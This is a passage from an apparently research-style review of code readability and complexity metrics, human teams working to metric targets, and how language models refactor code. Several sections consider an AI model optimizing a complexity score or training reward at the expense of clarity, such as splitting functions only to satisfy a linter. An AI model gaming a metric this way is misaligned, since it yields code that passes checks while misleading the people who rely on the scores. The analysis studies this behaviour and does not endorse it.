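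Adjusting for length can also reverse a comparison between programs. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for contest problems. OpenAI's o3 averaged more Pylint findings per program on hard problems than on easy ones (9.55 versus 6.4), but fewer per 100 lines of code (26 versus 52). Its programs for hard problems were three times as long.

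Comments confound the maintainability index in a similar way. On hard problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs of nearly equal length, 46 and 48 lines excluding comments and blanks, but the index was 70 for Gemini's programs and 43 for DeepSeek's. Gemini added about 17 comment lines per program and DeepSeek almost none. In Radon's version of the index, which Huang and colleagues used, Gemini's larger share of comments accounts for about 23 points of the 27-point difference.

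A failed solution may also have low complexity because it omits the branches that handle difficult cases, so Huang and colleagues also analyzed correct programs separately. Even code that passes its current tests may not stay correct when requirements change. Kadam cites an experiment in which systems of several cooperating models wrote code with a high maintainability index, but the code lost correctness after a requirement changed.

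### Learned readability models on AI-written Java

Learned models ought to have an advantage, since they are trained on people's ratings. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on code that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote to solve short programming puzzles in Java. The researchers kept 120 working programs of up to 50 lines and asked 390 programmers to judge about seven each.

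The table compares each model's classifications with the programmers' majority verdict. The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Model | Programs it called readable, of 120 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Scalabrino's | 73 | 0.325 |
| Mi's | 82 | 0.033 |
| Posnett's | 118 | −0.036 |
| Dorn's | 77 | −0.038 |

Three of these models had classified 83% to 85% of snippets correctly in their developers' own tests, all on human-written code. The programmers found 93 of the new programs readable and 16 unreadable, and were too divided to give a clear verdict on the other 11. A rule that called every program readable would therefore be right for 85% of those with a clear verdict, which is as accurate as the models were in their developers' tests. With only 16 unreadable programs, all four correlations are uncertain, but Scalabrino's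 model was clearly the most promising.

The programmers agreed only slightly, with a coefficient of 0.14 where 1 is perfect agreement, but this doesn't explain the three near-zero results. Each program received about 23 judgements. If 0.14 is roughly the correlation between two raters, the average of 23 would have a reliability of about 0.8, which is high enough for a good model to predict some of the variation.

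Interviews with 15 developers by Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that the models miss some of what developers notice when they compare programs. The developers most often mentioned how the code separated its functions, followed by style, naming and whether it gave enough context. Code length and nesting, which are easy to count, came up 13 times in about 120 remarks.

Training data is also a problem. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the evaluations in the available readability datasets were self-contradictory. A model trained on such ratings learns some of the contradictions. All these comparisons also rely on whether programmers called code readable and don't test whether they understood it.

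### LLM judges and human ratings

Language models can take account of names and purpose, but so far they haven't matched human ratings any better. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) had ten models rate 656 snippets from three older datasets and collected over 1.4 million ratings across varied prompts and settings. The correlations below are for general prompts that listed criteria such as naming and structure.

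| Language | Language models and people | Scalabrino's model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Python | 0.02 | – |
| CUDA (code for graphics processors) | 0.00 | – |

The Java comparison favours Scalabrino's model because its developers trained it on the same three datasets. The model's result on ChatGPT's programs is better evidence, since those programs were not in its training data.

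Human ratings of the Python snippets varied little. People called only 1.7% of them unreadable, and correlations tend to be low when nearly all the ratings are close together. But the models' ratings were no closer to the human ratings for CUDA, where people called 31% of the snippets unreadable. People called only 16% of the CUDA snippets readable, while the models called 49% readable.

Six of the ten models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the strongest were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Today's models may do much better, but a team would need to test its own judge against people to know. Good explanations aren't enough to show that a judge scores well. *From Metrics to Models*, a conference summary of the work, reports that when the researchers gave the models criteria that developers had named, the share of explanations for Java tests that discussed structure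 rose from 15% to 94%. The models' scores also became more variable.

These correlations would limit the benefit of best-of-n sampling even without any gaming. Under the normal model, picking the top-rated of sixteen programs improves comprehension by 0.44 standard deviations at Java's correlation and 0.04 at Python's. In both cases, the team has to generate fifteen extra programs and rate all sixteen.

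### What a modest correlation can justify

Whether correlations of about 0.3 are strong enough to be useful depends on the decision. Suppose a codebase has 1,000 functions and a reviewer reads the 100 with the worst scores. If scores and true difficulty follow a joint normal distribution, the metric performs as follows.

| Correlation | Of the 100 flagged, how many are among the 100 hardest | Chance of picking the harder of two random functions |
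|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 22 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 67% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the reviewer finds twice as many of the hardest functions by following the metric's list as by reading at random. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, so the list is a reasonable guide to where to look first. But it misses 78 of the 100 hardest functions, so it is weak evidence that the rest of the code is easy to understand.

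For a ranker or a training reward, the relevant column is instead the last one, because both use scores to favor one program over another. At 0.3, the choice would be wrong 40% of the time. The error rate may be even higher in practice, since candidate solutions to one task differ less in length and purpose than the snippets in these studies. A more relevant test is to change a program and check whether its score responds. *Back to the Future* (2026), which proposes a new readability model, does this by deliberately making Java and Python code less readable and checking whether the predicted readability falls.

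Large score differences show more reliably than small ones which function is harder to understand. At a correlation of 0.3, if two functions' scores are three standard deviations apart, the one with the worse score is harder about 75% of the time. If they are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, this falls to 52%. These studies therefore give some support to a lenient limit that catches only extreme functions, provided that the relation holds at the extremes, but almost none to a reward for lowering a function's complexity from 5 to 4.

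## What happened when human teams were held to code metrics

Readability metrics predict comprehension only weakly, even when programmers weren't trying to score well. It is disputed whether programmers behave differently once a metric becomes a target. Economists have a clear theory of why they would, and at least one software team visibly shaped its code around a limit. But well-documented cases of programmers deliberately gaming a code metric are hard to find, and many accounts are anecdotes or hypothetical examples.

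### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper shows that the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly and teachers respond strongly to money.

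In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for whatever it can measure. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, and leaving aside errors in measurement, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is

bonus = V − d × U

where V is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, U is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and d is how many hours of unmeasured work the extra hour displaces.

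Suppose an hour spent lowering complexity scores is worth $20 to a software team, and an hour spent making the design clear is worth $50. If each hour on the scores displaces six minutes of design work, the best bonus is $15 per hour, which is the $20 gained minus the $5 of design work lost. If it displaces half an hour, the result is −$5, so the team shouldn't reward lower scores at all. If an hour on the scores instead makes design work easier and leads the programmer to do twelve more minutes of it, the best bonus rises to $30. When the measure is noisy and the programmer dislikes risk, the bonus should be closer to zero.

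Holmstrom and Milgrom then consider a worker who doesn't care which task an hour goes to. Any bonus draws all the worker's effort to the measured task, because only extra hours spent there earn more money. Their example is a home-remodelling contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, a fixed fee is best. This conclusion relies on the assumption that people do some work without a bonus because, up to a point, they enjoy it.

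One of their remedies is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. That is difficult with code because the same lines determine both a function's complexity score and its clarity.

### Measuring for information

Critics of metric targets want teams to use scores only to decide where to look. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, explains why employees may doubt that a team will stop there. He separates motivational measurement, which is meant to change what people do, from informational measurement, which is meant to help managers understand or coordinate the work. The two differ only in how managers use the numbers. The same chart of complexity per developer can help a team plan its refactoring or help a manager decide who gets a raise.

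Employees know this, so unless they trust their managers unusually well, they prepare to be evaluated, whatever the official purpose is. They also infer from the choice of metric what management considers important. Austin mocks the popular comparison between metrics and the instruments in an airplane cockpit. An accurate version, he writes, would include gremlins who operate the wing flaps and also control what the instruments show, because they are afraid that the pilot will replace them.

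In the book's foreword, the software consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister call the result dysfunction, meaning that the measured number goes up while the goal behind it suffers. They believe that almost anything an organization measures will show some dysfunction. Austin's examples can't establish how common it is, since he deliberately searched for failures. He had good reason to, because people publicize their successes and forget the rest. That may also explain why so few failures involving code metrics are well documented.

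### Improvements that metrics did not register

In *Improving Code*, Pantiuchina, Lanza and Bavota (2018) studied how metrics change when developers sincerely try to improve their code, which is useful to know before asking whether developers game metrics. They searched more than 300 million GitHub commits for messages containing the word cohesion, coupling, complexity or readability. They kept Java commits that changed at most five files, then read the messages and selected those that clearly showed the developer intended an improvement. For each of the remaining 1,282 commits, from 986 systems, they computed metrics of the quality the developer had named, before and after the change.

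| Stated aim | Commits | Metric | Modified classes that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 81 | Lack of cohesion (LCOM, revised version) | 26% |
| Cohesion | 81 | Textual similarity of methods | 40% |
| Coupling | 493 | Coupling between objects (CBO) | 16% |
| Coupling | 493 | Number of distinct methods called | 22% |
| Complexity | 268 | Total cyclomatic complexity of the class | 13% |
| Readability | 440 | Buse and Weimer's model | 28% |
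| Readability | 440 | Scalabrino's model | 38% |

Many of the other classes may have kept the same score rather than getting worse. Across all the commits, only total cyclomatic complexity changed significantly. It increased, but the effect was negligible.

Pantiuchina and colleagues also examined 300 ordinary commits. LCOM, CBO and Scalabrino's model did slightly better in commits meant to improve them than in the ordinary ones, so these metrics reflected a little of what the developers intended. But total complexity did better in the ordinary commits.

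Each extracted method adds one to a class's total complexity, which helps explain the complexity result. In one commit, a developer wanted to reduce the cyclomatic complexity of a class that evaluates expressions in the Haxe programming language. One 834-line method identified each kind of statement and handled it. The developer moved the handling into 42 new methods, such as handleReturnStatement, and the class's total rose from 25 to 173.

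Pantiuchina and colleagues thought this change made the code simpler to work with. It would probably also have scored better under a limit on each function, but it would have scored worse under a target for the whole class. However, the 42 extra methods should have raised the total from 25 to only 67. The original 25 also looks low for a method that distinguished so many kinds of statement. The researchers' tool may have missed some of the original branches, and if so, it could have exaggerated other increases too.

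Other disagreements arose because developers were trying to improve something the metric doesn't measure. One developer replaced a direct constructor call with a call to a factory method, so that later changes to one class would be less likely to affect the other. This added dependencies, and CBO got worse by 16% on average. Another replaced the number 0 with a constant called LEFT_ALIGNMENT. Readers could then see what the zero was for, but the score stayed the same under both readability models.

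Metric changes sometimes matched developers' intentions. When a developer extracted six methods from a long one to make it more readable, the class's score on Scalabrino's model rose from 0.32 to 0.56. When developers succeeded in reducing total complexity, they mostly did so by removing unnecessary *if* branches.

The study set no targets, so it is not evidence of gaming. It also can't show that the developers were right, because a commit message records only what the developer intended, and nobody tested whether readers understood the new versions better. Pantiuchina and colleagues had no information about the developers' experience, and some of the metrics may be too coarse to detect small changes to one class.

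If a company had paid developers for each class whose total complexity fell, it would have paid for 13% of the classes in the complexity commits. To earn the bonus more often, developers would have had to make different changes. Some might have looked for unnecessary branches to remove, which would be welcome, but others might have merged methods just to lower the total.

### A limit of ten points per class

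In *Cognitive-Driven Development Helps Software Teams to Keep Code Units Under the Limit!*, Pinto and de Souza (2022) followed a team at Zup Innovation, a Brazilian technology company, for about a year as it built Handora, an online system for training new programmers. The team worked under a limit set through Cognitive-Driven Development, a method inspired by the theory that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. A team using the method lists the constructs that make code harder to understand, gives each a score, and sets a maximum score for every class.

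The Handora team counted one point for each branch, each condition, each exception-handling block, and each use of certain classes from its own project. Selected outside libraries counted for half a point. No class was supposed to exceed 10 points, and the team learned to treat a class over the limit like one that doesn't compile. Under these rules, fee(order), with six branches (each *else* counts) and four conditions, would score 10 points, the limit for a whole class.

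Average class size rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while the number of classes kept growing almost linearly. In the latest release, classes averaged 59 lines, including comments and blanks. Methods averaged under seven lines. The developers attributed the small classes to the limit, and one of them thought that a limit of 30 would have led to larger ones. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody built a version without the limit for comparison.

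Some of the code did not fit. Up to 14% of classes were over the limit at one time, and the team dealt with two groups of them differently:

- Some classes defined the format of messages between services. Splitting them would have changed the messages and affected the programs that received them, so the team raised their limit to 20.
- The core classes implemented the learning theories behind the product. The team split these over several files, an idea it took from the programming language C#, and often gave the files names like PartialClass$1, PartialClass$2 and PartialClass$3.

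The numbered files resemble the bad split of fee(order) in the earlier example. Each is small enough, but its name doesn't describe its contents, and a reader may need all three to understand the class. The team acknowledged that the names could confuse new colleagues and that moving between the files was not straightforward. An outside constraint prevented a harmful split in the message classes, but only the developers' own judgement could have prevented one in the core classes.

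The limit also affected which code the team left alone. The longest method in the system had 70 lines, but its class scored exactly 10. When Pinto and de Souza asked about it, the engineers said there was no point in refactoring even a large method if its class was under the limit. The team focused on the part of the job it measured, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict. However, the study mentions no bonus for low scores, so an agreed rule seems to have been enough to have this effect.

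The developers did all of this openly. They regularly discussed the limit and told the researchers about the numbered files themselves. The study may be too favourable to the method, since de Souza was the team's chief technology officer and the engineers were early adopters. Pinto and de Souza did not measure comprehension, but they suspect that small classes may have more relationships with one another and require more navigation. They planned to investigate whether this makes the code harder to understand.

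### Line counts and test coverage

Programmers tell stories about managers who paid by the line and got longer programs, but a well-documented case with before-and-after figures is hard to find. Limits on length create the opposite incentive. The Handora team preferred its points to a line limit because a short class can still be complicated and because line counts include comments and declarations, which add no complexity.

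Accounts of test coverage are more specific but not much better documented. DZone's *Project Hygiene, Part 2*, an article by a working programmer, describes how developers could pass a quality gate without testing the code that matters. They could tell the tool to ignore untested files, or add classes the product never uses and test those.

Suppose a project has 10,000 lines, tests cover 7,500 of them, and the coverage gate requires 80%. The developers could reach 80% in several ways.

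| Method | Lines affected |
|---|---|
| Write tests for uncovered code | 500 |
| Exclude uncovered code from the count | 625 |
| Add unused code and test it | 2,500 |

Excluding code takes a line or two in a configuration file, so it is by far the least work. The article presents these tricks as possibilities and doesn't claim that any particular team used them.

Its author did see something similar with a gate that required all tests to pass. On one project, tests failed at random about as often as they passed, and the developers restarted the test run until it succeeded. If each run passes half the time, a developer who restarts it up to three times will get through the gate 94% of the time. The failures happened because some tests left data in the database that disrupted other tests. The developers probably just wanted to get on with their work, but the fault still got through the gate.

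The evidence for deliberate gaming is thin. Researchers can see in a project's history that somebody split a function or suppressed a warning, but they can rarely tell why. Many of the suppressed warnings that Hu and colleagues counted were false alarms, so developers may have had good reason to suppress them. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which architects often changed the model of the intended design instead of the code, but the architects may have been correcting an outdated model.

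A better test would compare the same teams before and after they adopt a complexity limit of 10. If the number of functions scoring 9 or 10 rises sharply and the number scoring 11 or 12 falls sharply, the developers are responding to the limit. Readers could then judge whether the functions just under the limit are clearer than before.

### From programmers to models

Nobody seems to have compared how programmers and language models behave when given the same metric target, so how far the human evidence applies to models is debatable.

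The part of the theory that depends on scarce effort applies least to a model, which has no salary or career to protect and doesn't get tired of design work after an hour of fixing warnings. Its budget of tokens or tool calls may be limited, but a developer can usually increase it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, d could be close to zero. Lowering the score can still conflict with clarity, though, because a class split into three numbered files is awkward to read however much effort goes into it.

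Reinforcement learning resembles a bonus more closely than prompting does. If the reward consists of passing tests and a low complexity score, it includes no credit for clear names or sensible boundaries between functions. The model may still produce them from habits learned in earlier training, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker does some work for a fixed wage. But reinforcement learning provides no incentive to keep those habits where they reduce the reward.

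Austin's distinction is easier to maintain with models than with people. Employees who hear about a dashboard draw their own conclusions about how it will be used, but a model can't respond to a score that never reaches its prompt, ranking or training. A team can therefore measure complexity only for information, provided that the agent can't find the limit in the repository's linter configuration and developers don't keep adjusting the prompt to improve the score.

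People also face obstacles that models don't. The Handora team counted its points by hand, found this tedious and error-prone, and made several commits just to correct the totals. Other teams at Zup declined to adopt the method because they were behind schedule. Someone who names a file PartialClass$1 may have to defend the choice to colleagues and work with the file for years. An agent with an analyzer gets an exact score within seconds and can try dozens of versions before anyone looks, so the human cases may understate how far a generator would pursue a score. That speed also makes real improvements easier, such as moving 42 cases into well-named methods, which is dull work for a person.

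Models learn from code that people wrote under such rules. Public repositories contain suppressed warnings, docstrings that repeat the function's name, and probably many functions that somebody split to satisfy a linter. A model could have learned to do these things whenever a project looks strict, even if nobody rewards it for a score. A team could test this by adding a linter configuration with a complexity limit of 10 to half of its test repositories, without mentioning it in the prompt, and comparing how the agent divides its functions in each half.

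## What refactoring by language models does to scores and to clarity

Language models tend to split functions, add helpers and delete comments even when a developer asks only for more readable code. The result can look just like code that an agent split up to satisfy a linter. But if the prompt set no limit and nobody ranked or rewarded the output by its scores, the edits come from the model's habits, not from optimizing a metric. They should then be judged by whether they help readers.

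### A hundred classes, rewritten ten times

Midolo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 Python classes from ClassEval, a benchmark with a reference solution and tests for every class. They listed 29 standard refactorings in the prompt and told the model to apply those that fitted, without mentioning complexity limits, linter warnings or readability scores. They repeated this ten times for each class, which produced 1,000 rewrites.

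The model's most frequent change was Extract Method, which moves part of a method into a new one and which it used 950 times. It used Replace Temp with Query, which replaces a local variable with a call to a method that computes the same value, 671 times. Both changes add a method that the reader may have to open. The model also merged methods back into their callers 608 times, but it renamed a variable only 5 times. These counts appear to come from the model's own lists of its changes, so they may not be exact.

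The rewritten classes had fewer style warnings and slightly lower cognitive complexity. Cyclomatic complexity, length, and the number of design problems reported by SonarSource's analyzer hardly changed. The clearest improvement was in the results from Flake8, a Python linter. In one class, the number of issues it reported fell from 22 to 10, and its warnings about excessive cognitive complexity disappeared.

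After refactoring, the average readability score on Scalabrino's learned model fell from 0.620 to 0.596, a modest drop of about a quarter of the standard deviation of the original scores. The score worsened in 70.7% of tasks.

Midolo and colleagues describe the difference as not statistically significant, with a p-value of 1.000. However, their test asked only whether the rewrites scored higher than the originals, and a p-value near 1 in such a test means that the scores moved the other way. Their test statistic, 1,350 for 99 classes, allows a rough check. If refactoring made no difference, its expected value would be

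99 × 100 / 4 = 2,475

with a standard deviation of about 287. The result is almost four standard deviations below that, so a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.0001. The fall in the score is therefore real, but nobody asked people to read the rewrites, and the learned model agreed only weakly with programmers about ChatGPT's Java code. Some of the fall could also reflect missing comments.

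The largest drop that Midolo and colleagues illustrate, from 0.56 to 0.24, is easier to judge by eye. It occurred in a class for complex-number arithmetic. The class's addition method, shown here slightly abridged and with shorter parameter names, changed as follows.

```python
# before
def add(a, b):
    real = a.real + b.real
    imaginary = a.imag + b.imag
    return complex(real, imaginary)

# after
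def add(a, b):
    return _calculate(a, b, lambda ar, br, ai, bi: (ar + br, ai + bi))

def _calculate(a, b, operation):    # shared by all four operations
    real = operation(a.real, b.real, a.imag, b.imag)    # holds both parts
    return complex(real[0], real[1])
```

A lambda is a small function without a name. To check the new version, a reader has to match its four parameters with the four arguments in `_calculate` and notice that the variable `real` also holds the imaginary part. The helper saves the other methods only a single call to `complex`. Neither version contains a branch, so the change wasn't needed to meet any complexity limit.

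A rewrite of the `check_in` method in a hotel-booking class looked tidier but introduced a bug. The method takes the number of rooms a guest wants to occupy. Suppose the guest has booked two.

| Rooms requested | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One room left on the booking | One room left on the booking |
| 2 | Booking removed | Booking removed |
| 3 | Refused, booking unchanged | Booking drops to −1 rooms |

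The model moved the work into four helpers, leaving a short method that reads almost like English. A tool would count four decisions in the original and three in the rewrite (two in `check_in` and an *and* in one of the helpers). The rewrite dropped the decision that turned away guests who asked for too many rooms. One of the new names, `is_correct_room_number`, could also mislead a reader, because it sounds as if it checks a door number rather than how many rooms the guest wants.

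The benchmark's tests caught this bug. In an average run, 84.4% of the rewritten classes passed all their tests, and about 11 of the 100 never passed in ten attempts. Midolo and colleagues used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, and newer models probably break fewer classes. The classes were reference solutions, which left less room for improvement than ordinary code would.

### Five rounds of readability refactoring

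A newer model, GPT-5.1, also split methods when asked only for readability. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, tested it on 230 Java files of 50 to 200 lines from a public collection of algorithms. The basic prompt was a single sentence asking for improved readability. The researchers fed each result back to the model, for five rounds in total, with no memory of earlier requests.

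They also prepared two damaged copies of every file, one with meaningless names and comments and the other with no comments. The table shows how many lines the model left unchanged in each round.

| Round | Original files | Meaningless names and comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 65% | 71% |
| 3 | 86% | 80% | 82% |
| 4 | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% | 89% |

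The model did most of its restructuring in the first two rounds. It renamed variables and methods, moved code into new methods and removed nearly all comments inside the code. From the third round on, it made mostly small edits but never stopped completely, so a loop set to run until nothing changes could take a long time to finish.

On average, the original files grew from 58 to about 73 lines of code and from 3.1 to about 6 methods. Ignoring code outside methods, the average method shrank from 19 lines to 12. The files would therefore do better against a limit on method length, although the reader has a quarter more code to read. Peitek and colleagues had chosen files that already followed good practice, and they interpret the continuing changes as a tendency to over-refactor.

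The three versions of each file became structurally alike, which Peitek and colleagues take as a sign that the model has an internal idea of readable code. The model may equally apply one preferred style to everything. Restoring meaningful names to a file that has lost them must help readers. Doubling the number of methods in a well-written file is much less clearly helpful, and the researchers did not measure readability or comprehension.

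The deleted comments may have contained information that later rounds of refactoring will lack. If one of them gave the reason for a rule, the model cannot recover that reason from the code.

More specific prompts changed this behavior. When Peitek and colleagues asked the model to pay special attention to names, the number of methods stayed fairly steady, but the renaming continued. In the original files, renaming affected about 20% of lines per round on average, compared with 5% under the basic prompt. The model sometimes switched back and forth between similar names because it couldn't see which names it had already tried. A prompt about comments led to more comments in the first round and few changes after that.

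Peitek and colleagues ran existing tests on 154 of the files and their rewrites. Of 59,489 test results, 1,070 were failures, and the pass rate dropped by less than one percentage point per round. The failures typically involved edge cases such as empty input, which a reviewer could easily miss in a file where over half the lines had changed. The refactoring pattern was similar in 17 files from projects created after the model's training data ended.

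### Giving the model a list of smells

When the prompt does include an analyzer's findings, models are very good at removing them. *REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) describes a workflow that runs the analyzer PMD on a Java file, gives the model a prioritized list of the code smells PMD finds (patterns that often indicate poor design), and runs PMD again on the result. The paper tests this workflow with three models on 450 files from 15 open-source systems. The changes below are in the totals over all the files.

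| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected smells | −68% | −73% | −68% |
| Cyclomatic complexity | −0.5% | −21% | −7% |
| Maintainability index (higher is better) | −0.4% | +2% | 0% |
| Lack of cohesion (LCOM) | +3% | −42% | −18% |
| Lines of code | −2% | −16% | −3% |

PMD supplied both the refactoring targets and the final count of smells, so the other metrics in the table are a more independent test. Apart from the reductions in smells, only Gemini's improvements in cyclomatic complexity and cohesion were statistically significant. GPT-5.5 removed two-thirds of the smells but barely changed the other metrics.

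Gemini's better results may come partly from deleting code. In its outputs with fewer smells, it removed an average of 55 lines per file and added 14. It also deleted public methods in 71 outputs, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Claude Opus 4.8. Deleting methods usually lowers a class's total complexity, but the program no longer compiles if another file calls one of them.

The totals also don't show how a typical file changed. In a subset of 150 files, the median output gained four lines, so the overall reduction in length must come from a minority of files that shrank a lot. Before refactoring, the critical, major and minor smells add up to the total of 3,021. Afterwards, they fall short of each model's total by 391 to 533. The remainder could be new smells of some other severity, in which case the reductions of around 90% for major smells look better than the overall result.

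Waseem and colleagues also tried a plain prompt to reduce the detected smells, using the same models on the 150-file subset. It reduced smells by a median of 21%, compared with 100% for the full workflow. It also changed a median of 65 lines instead of 14, and removed public methods more than twice as often. This favours precise targets, since a model told which lines an analyzer flags has less need to rewrite the rest.

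The plain prompt appeared safer on one check, which tested whether outputs kept the calls that deliberately stop a program or test when something is wrong. All of the plain prompt's outputs passed, compared with 58% of the workflow's. But the failures may be caused by something in the files rather than the models' edits. In the main experiment, exactly 193 outputs from each of the three models failed this check, and models with such different editing styles are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes.

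### Lower complexity with more code or less

Models can reduce complexity without a complexity target. *Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 on 61 refactorings from Martin Fowler's standard catalogue. Some prompts named the refactoring or described its steps. Another gave only the general goal of improving readability, maintainability and quality without changing behaviour.

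GPT-4o mini produced Fowler's intended refactoring in 29.5% of cases when given only the goal, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 36.1%. When given the steps, DeepSeek-V3 completed all 61. Yet Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues found that giving only the goal often led to better scores, such as lower complexity. Fowler had chosen each refactoring to solve a particular design problem, and the models often made a different change that scored better. That change isn't necessarily worse, but a lower complexity count doesn't show that it solved the design problem.

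Length is harder to interpret in this comparison because some of the catalogue's snippets are incomplete, and the models tried to fill in the missing parts. Other experiments produced much shorter code. In *Code Refactoring with LLM* (2025), average length fell from 18–21 lines to 7–10 across five programming languages, while complexity stayed the same or fell slightly. For C++, average cyclomatic complexity went from 5.00 to 4.22, which means the code went from about one decision every five lines to one every two or three. The shorter code would do better under a length limit, but a reader has nearly as many decisions to follow in far fewer lines.

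Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 refactored Python programs with examples of less complex code in its prompt. Among the programs that still worked, complexity fell by 17% and length by 26% on average. So although GPT-5.1 lengthened tidy Java files by spreading them over more methods, refactoring by models doesn't always make code longer.

### What people thought of the rewrites

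People who rated refactored code usually preferred it to the original. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* (2025), nine developers each reviewed 20 code samples in their original form and as refactored by three models. On a scale where zero is neutral, the originals averaged −0.13 for readability, DeepSeek-Coder's versions averaged 0.87, and Qwen2.5-Coder's did best. The developers also said they would feel more comfortable adding features to the refactored code, but they did not have to add any.

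Models can match human developers in readability ratings of refactored code. *MANTRA* (2025) presents a system of cooperating model agents and compares its refactorings with those of human developers. Participants rated the system's code 4.15 for readability on average and the developers' code 4.02, a difference too small to mean much. The developers did clearly better at Inline Method, which merges a method into its caller. Their versions scored 8.5% higher for readability, and participants preferred them far more often, partly because the developers had also made other improvements. Models may be better at adding a layer of indirection than at removing one, but a single type of refactoring is weak evidence for that.

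These ratings don't necessarily contradict the fall in readability scores that Midolo and colleagues found, because the experiments started from different code. Nine developers had rated the original samples slightly below neutral, which left room for improvement. ClassEval's reference solutions were mostly in good order, and a model given a list of 29 refactorings will apply some of them even when the code doesn't need them.

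Ratings can also be a poor guide to performance, as da Costa and colleagues found with novices. The hotel-booking rewrite would probably have done well in a survey, because short methods with descriptive names look well organized at a glance.

The most direct evidence that a complexity limit can help readers comes from beginners. Saha, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers*, wrote a prompt based on Cognitive-Driven Development, the points system that the Handora team used. Under the prompt, the model must keep each function to at most 7 points and use clear names, less nesting and a sensible order of statements. In a study with 20 first-semester students, self-reported ability to identify what functions do rose by 31.3%, and ratings of the code's structure rose by 22.0%.

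Saha and colleagues also compared their points-based prompt with a general request for readable code, using GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2 on thousands of short Python programs. The general request more often raised cyclomatic and cognitive complexity, and it broke more programs. The points-based prompt reduced failures by 54% to 71% and kept the code closer to the original. Much of that improvement probably came from added rules rather than from the points. After examining the errors that the general request caused, the researchers had prohibited changes such as replacing 3.14 with Python's more precise value of π.

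The experiment with students therefore can't separate the effect of the limit from that of better names. It still suggests that a complexity target doesn't have to lead to obscure code, since students apparently found the code easier to understand when a modest limit was combined with instructions about what readers need. The reported gains are the students' own assessments, so they don't show whether students could also predict the code's output more accurately.

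Developers' edits are another kind of evidence, because people who plan to keep code have a reason to correct it. *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (2026) examines what developers changed in ChatGPT's suggestions before committing them.

| Change | Cases |
|---|---|
| Renaming | 44 |
| Improving documentation | 37 |
| Restructuring | 36 |
| Splitting logic | 33 |
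| Cleaning up | 29 |
| Simplifying | 25 |
| Changing a data type | 7 |

Renaming and documentation top the list, and complexity scores measure neither. But developers also split logic further in 33 cases, more often than they simplified it. They evidently don't consider every extra function over-abstraction.

### Telling habit from gaming

The complex-number class shows over-abstraction without gaming, since the prompt contained no score and the rewrite didn't reduce a branch count. The extra methods in Peitek and colleagues' experiment also came from a plain request for readability. The models in *REFINE*, however, received a list of smells to remove, so their results show how models refactor when the target is an analyzer's output. Even there, a short helper could come from the list or from the model's usual style.

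A team can separate the effect of a target from the agent's habits by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the target. Suppose files start with an average of 3 methods, and the agent leaves 6 without a complexity limit and 8 with a limit of 10. Habit then accounts for three of the five additional methods and the limit for two. Chapados and colleagues used this kind of control group, so their findings about split functions are evidence about complexity feedback and not just about models' coding habits. If they had compared the final code only with the original, they would have attributed the whole change to the feedback.

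The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Deleting the complexity limit from the prompt would remove two methods in this example and leave the other three. To change the habit, the team has to make a narrower request, as Peitek and colleagues did with their prompt about names, or leave code alone unless a reader has trouble with it.

A real target doesn't always have dramatic effects either. Chen Kuang Piao and colleagues describe a loop that repeatedly picked the most complex method in a program, asked a model to simplify it and rejected any version that failed the tests. After 20 rounds, average cyclomatic complexity had fallen by at most 10.4%. The tests would have caught a rewrite like the one of `check_in` if one of them had included a request for a third room.

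## Whether stronger optimization widens the gap

A complexity target can be a sentence in a prompt or a reward that a model receives thousands of times during training. Critics of metric targets expect weak optimization to bring the easy improvements and stronger optimization to bring whatever other changes raise the score. Defenders reply that tests and reviewers can catch the worst of these changes. To test the critics' prediction, researchers have to track two measures as optimization gets stronger, the score that the generator is optimizing and one that it isn't.

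The second half of Kadam's review, published in October 2026, reports an experiment that gave each technique the same number of model calls, usually four, on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two sizes of Gemma 4. For every program, Kadam recorded maintainability issues per thousand lines, the average cognitive complexity of a function, and a length-adjusted rating from 1 to 5 by an LLM judge. The review is a single-author preprint. Cerby, the software company where Kadam works, paid for the experiment, and all the human raters worked there too.

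### Asking for quality

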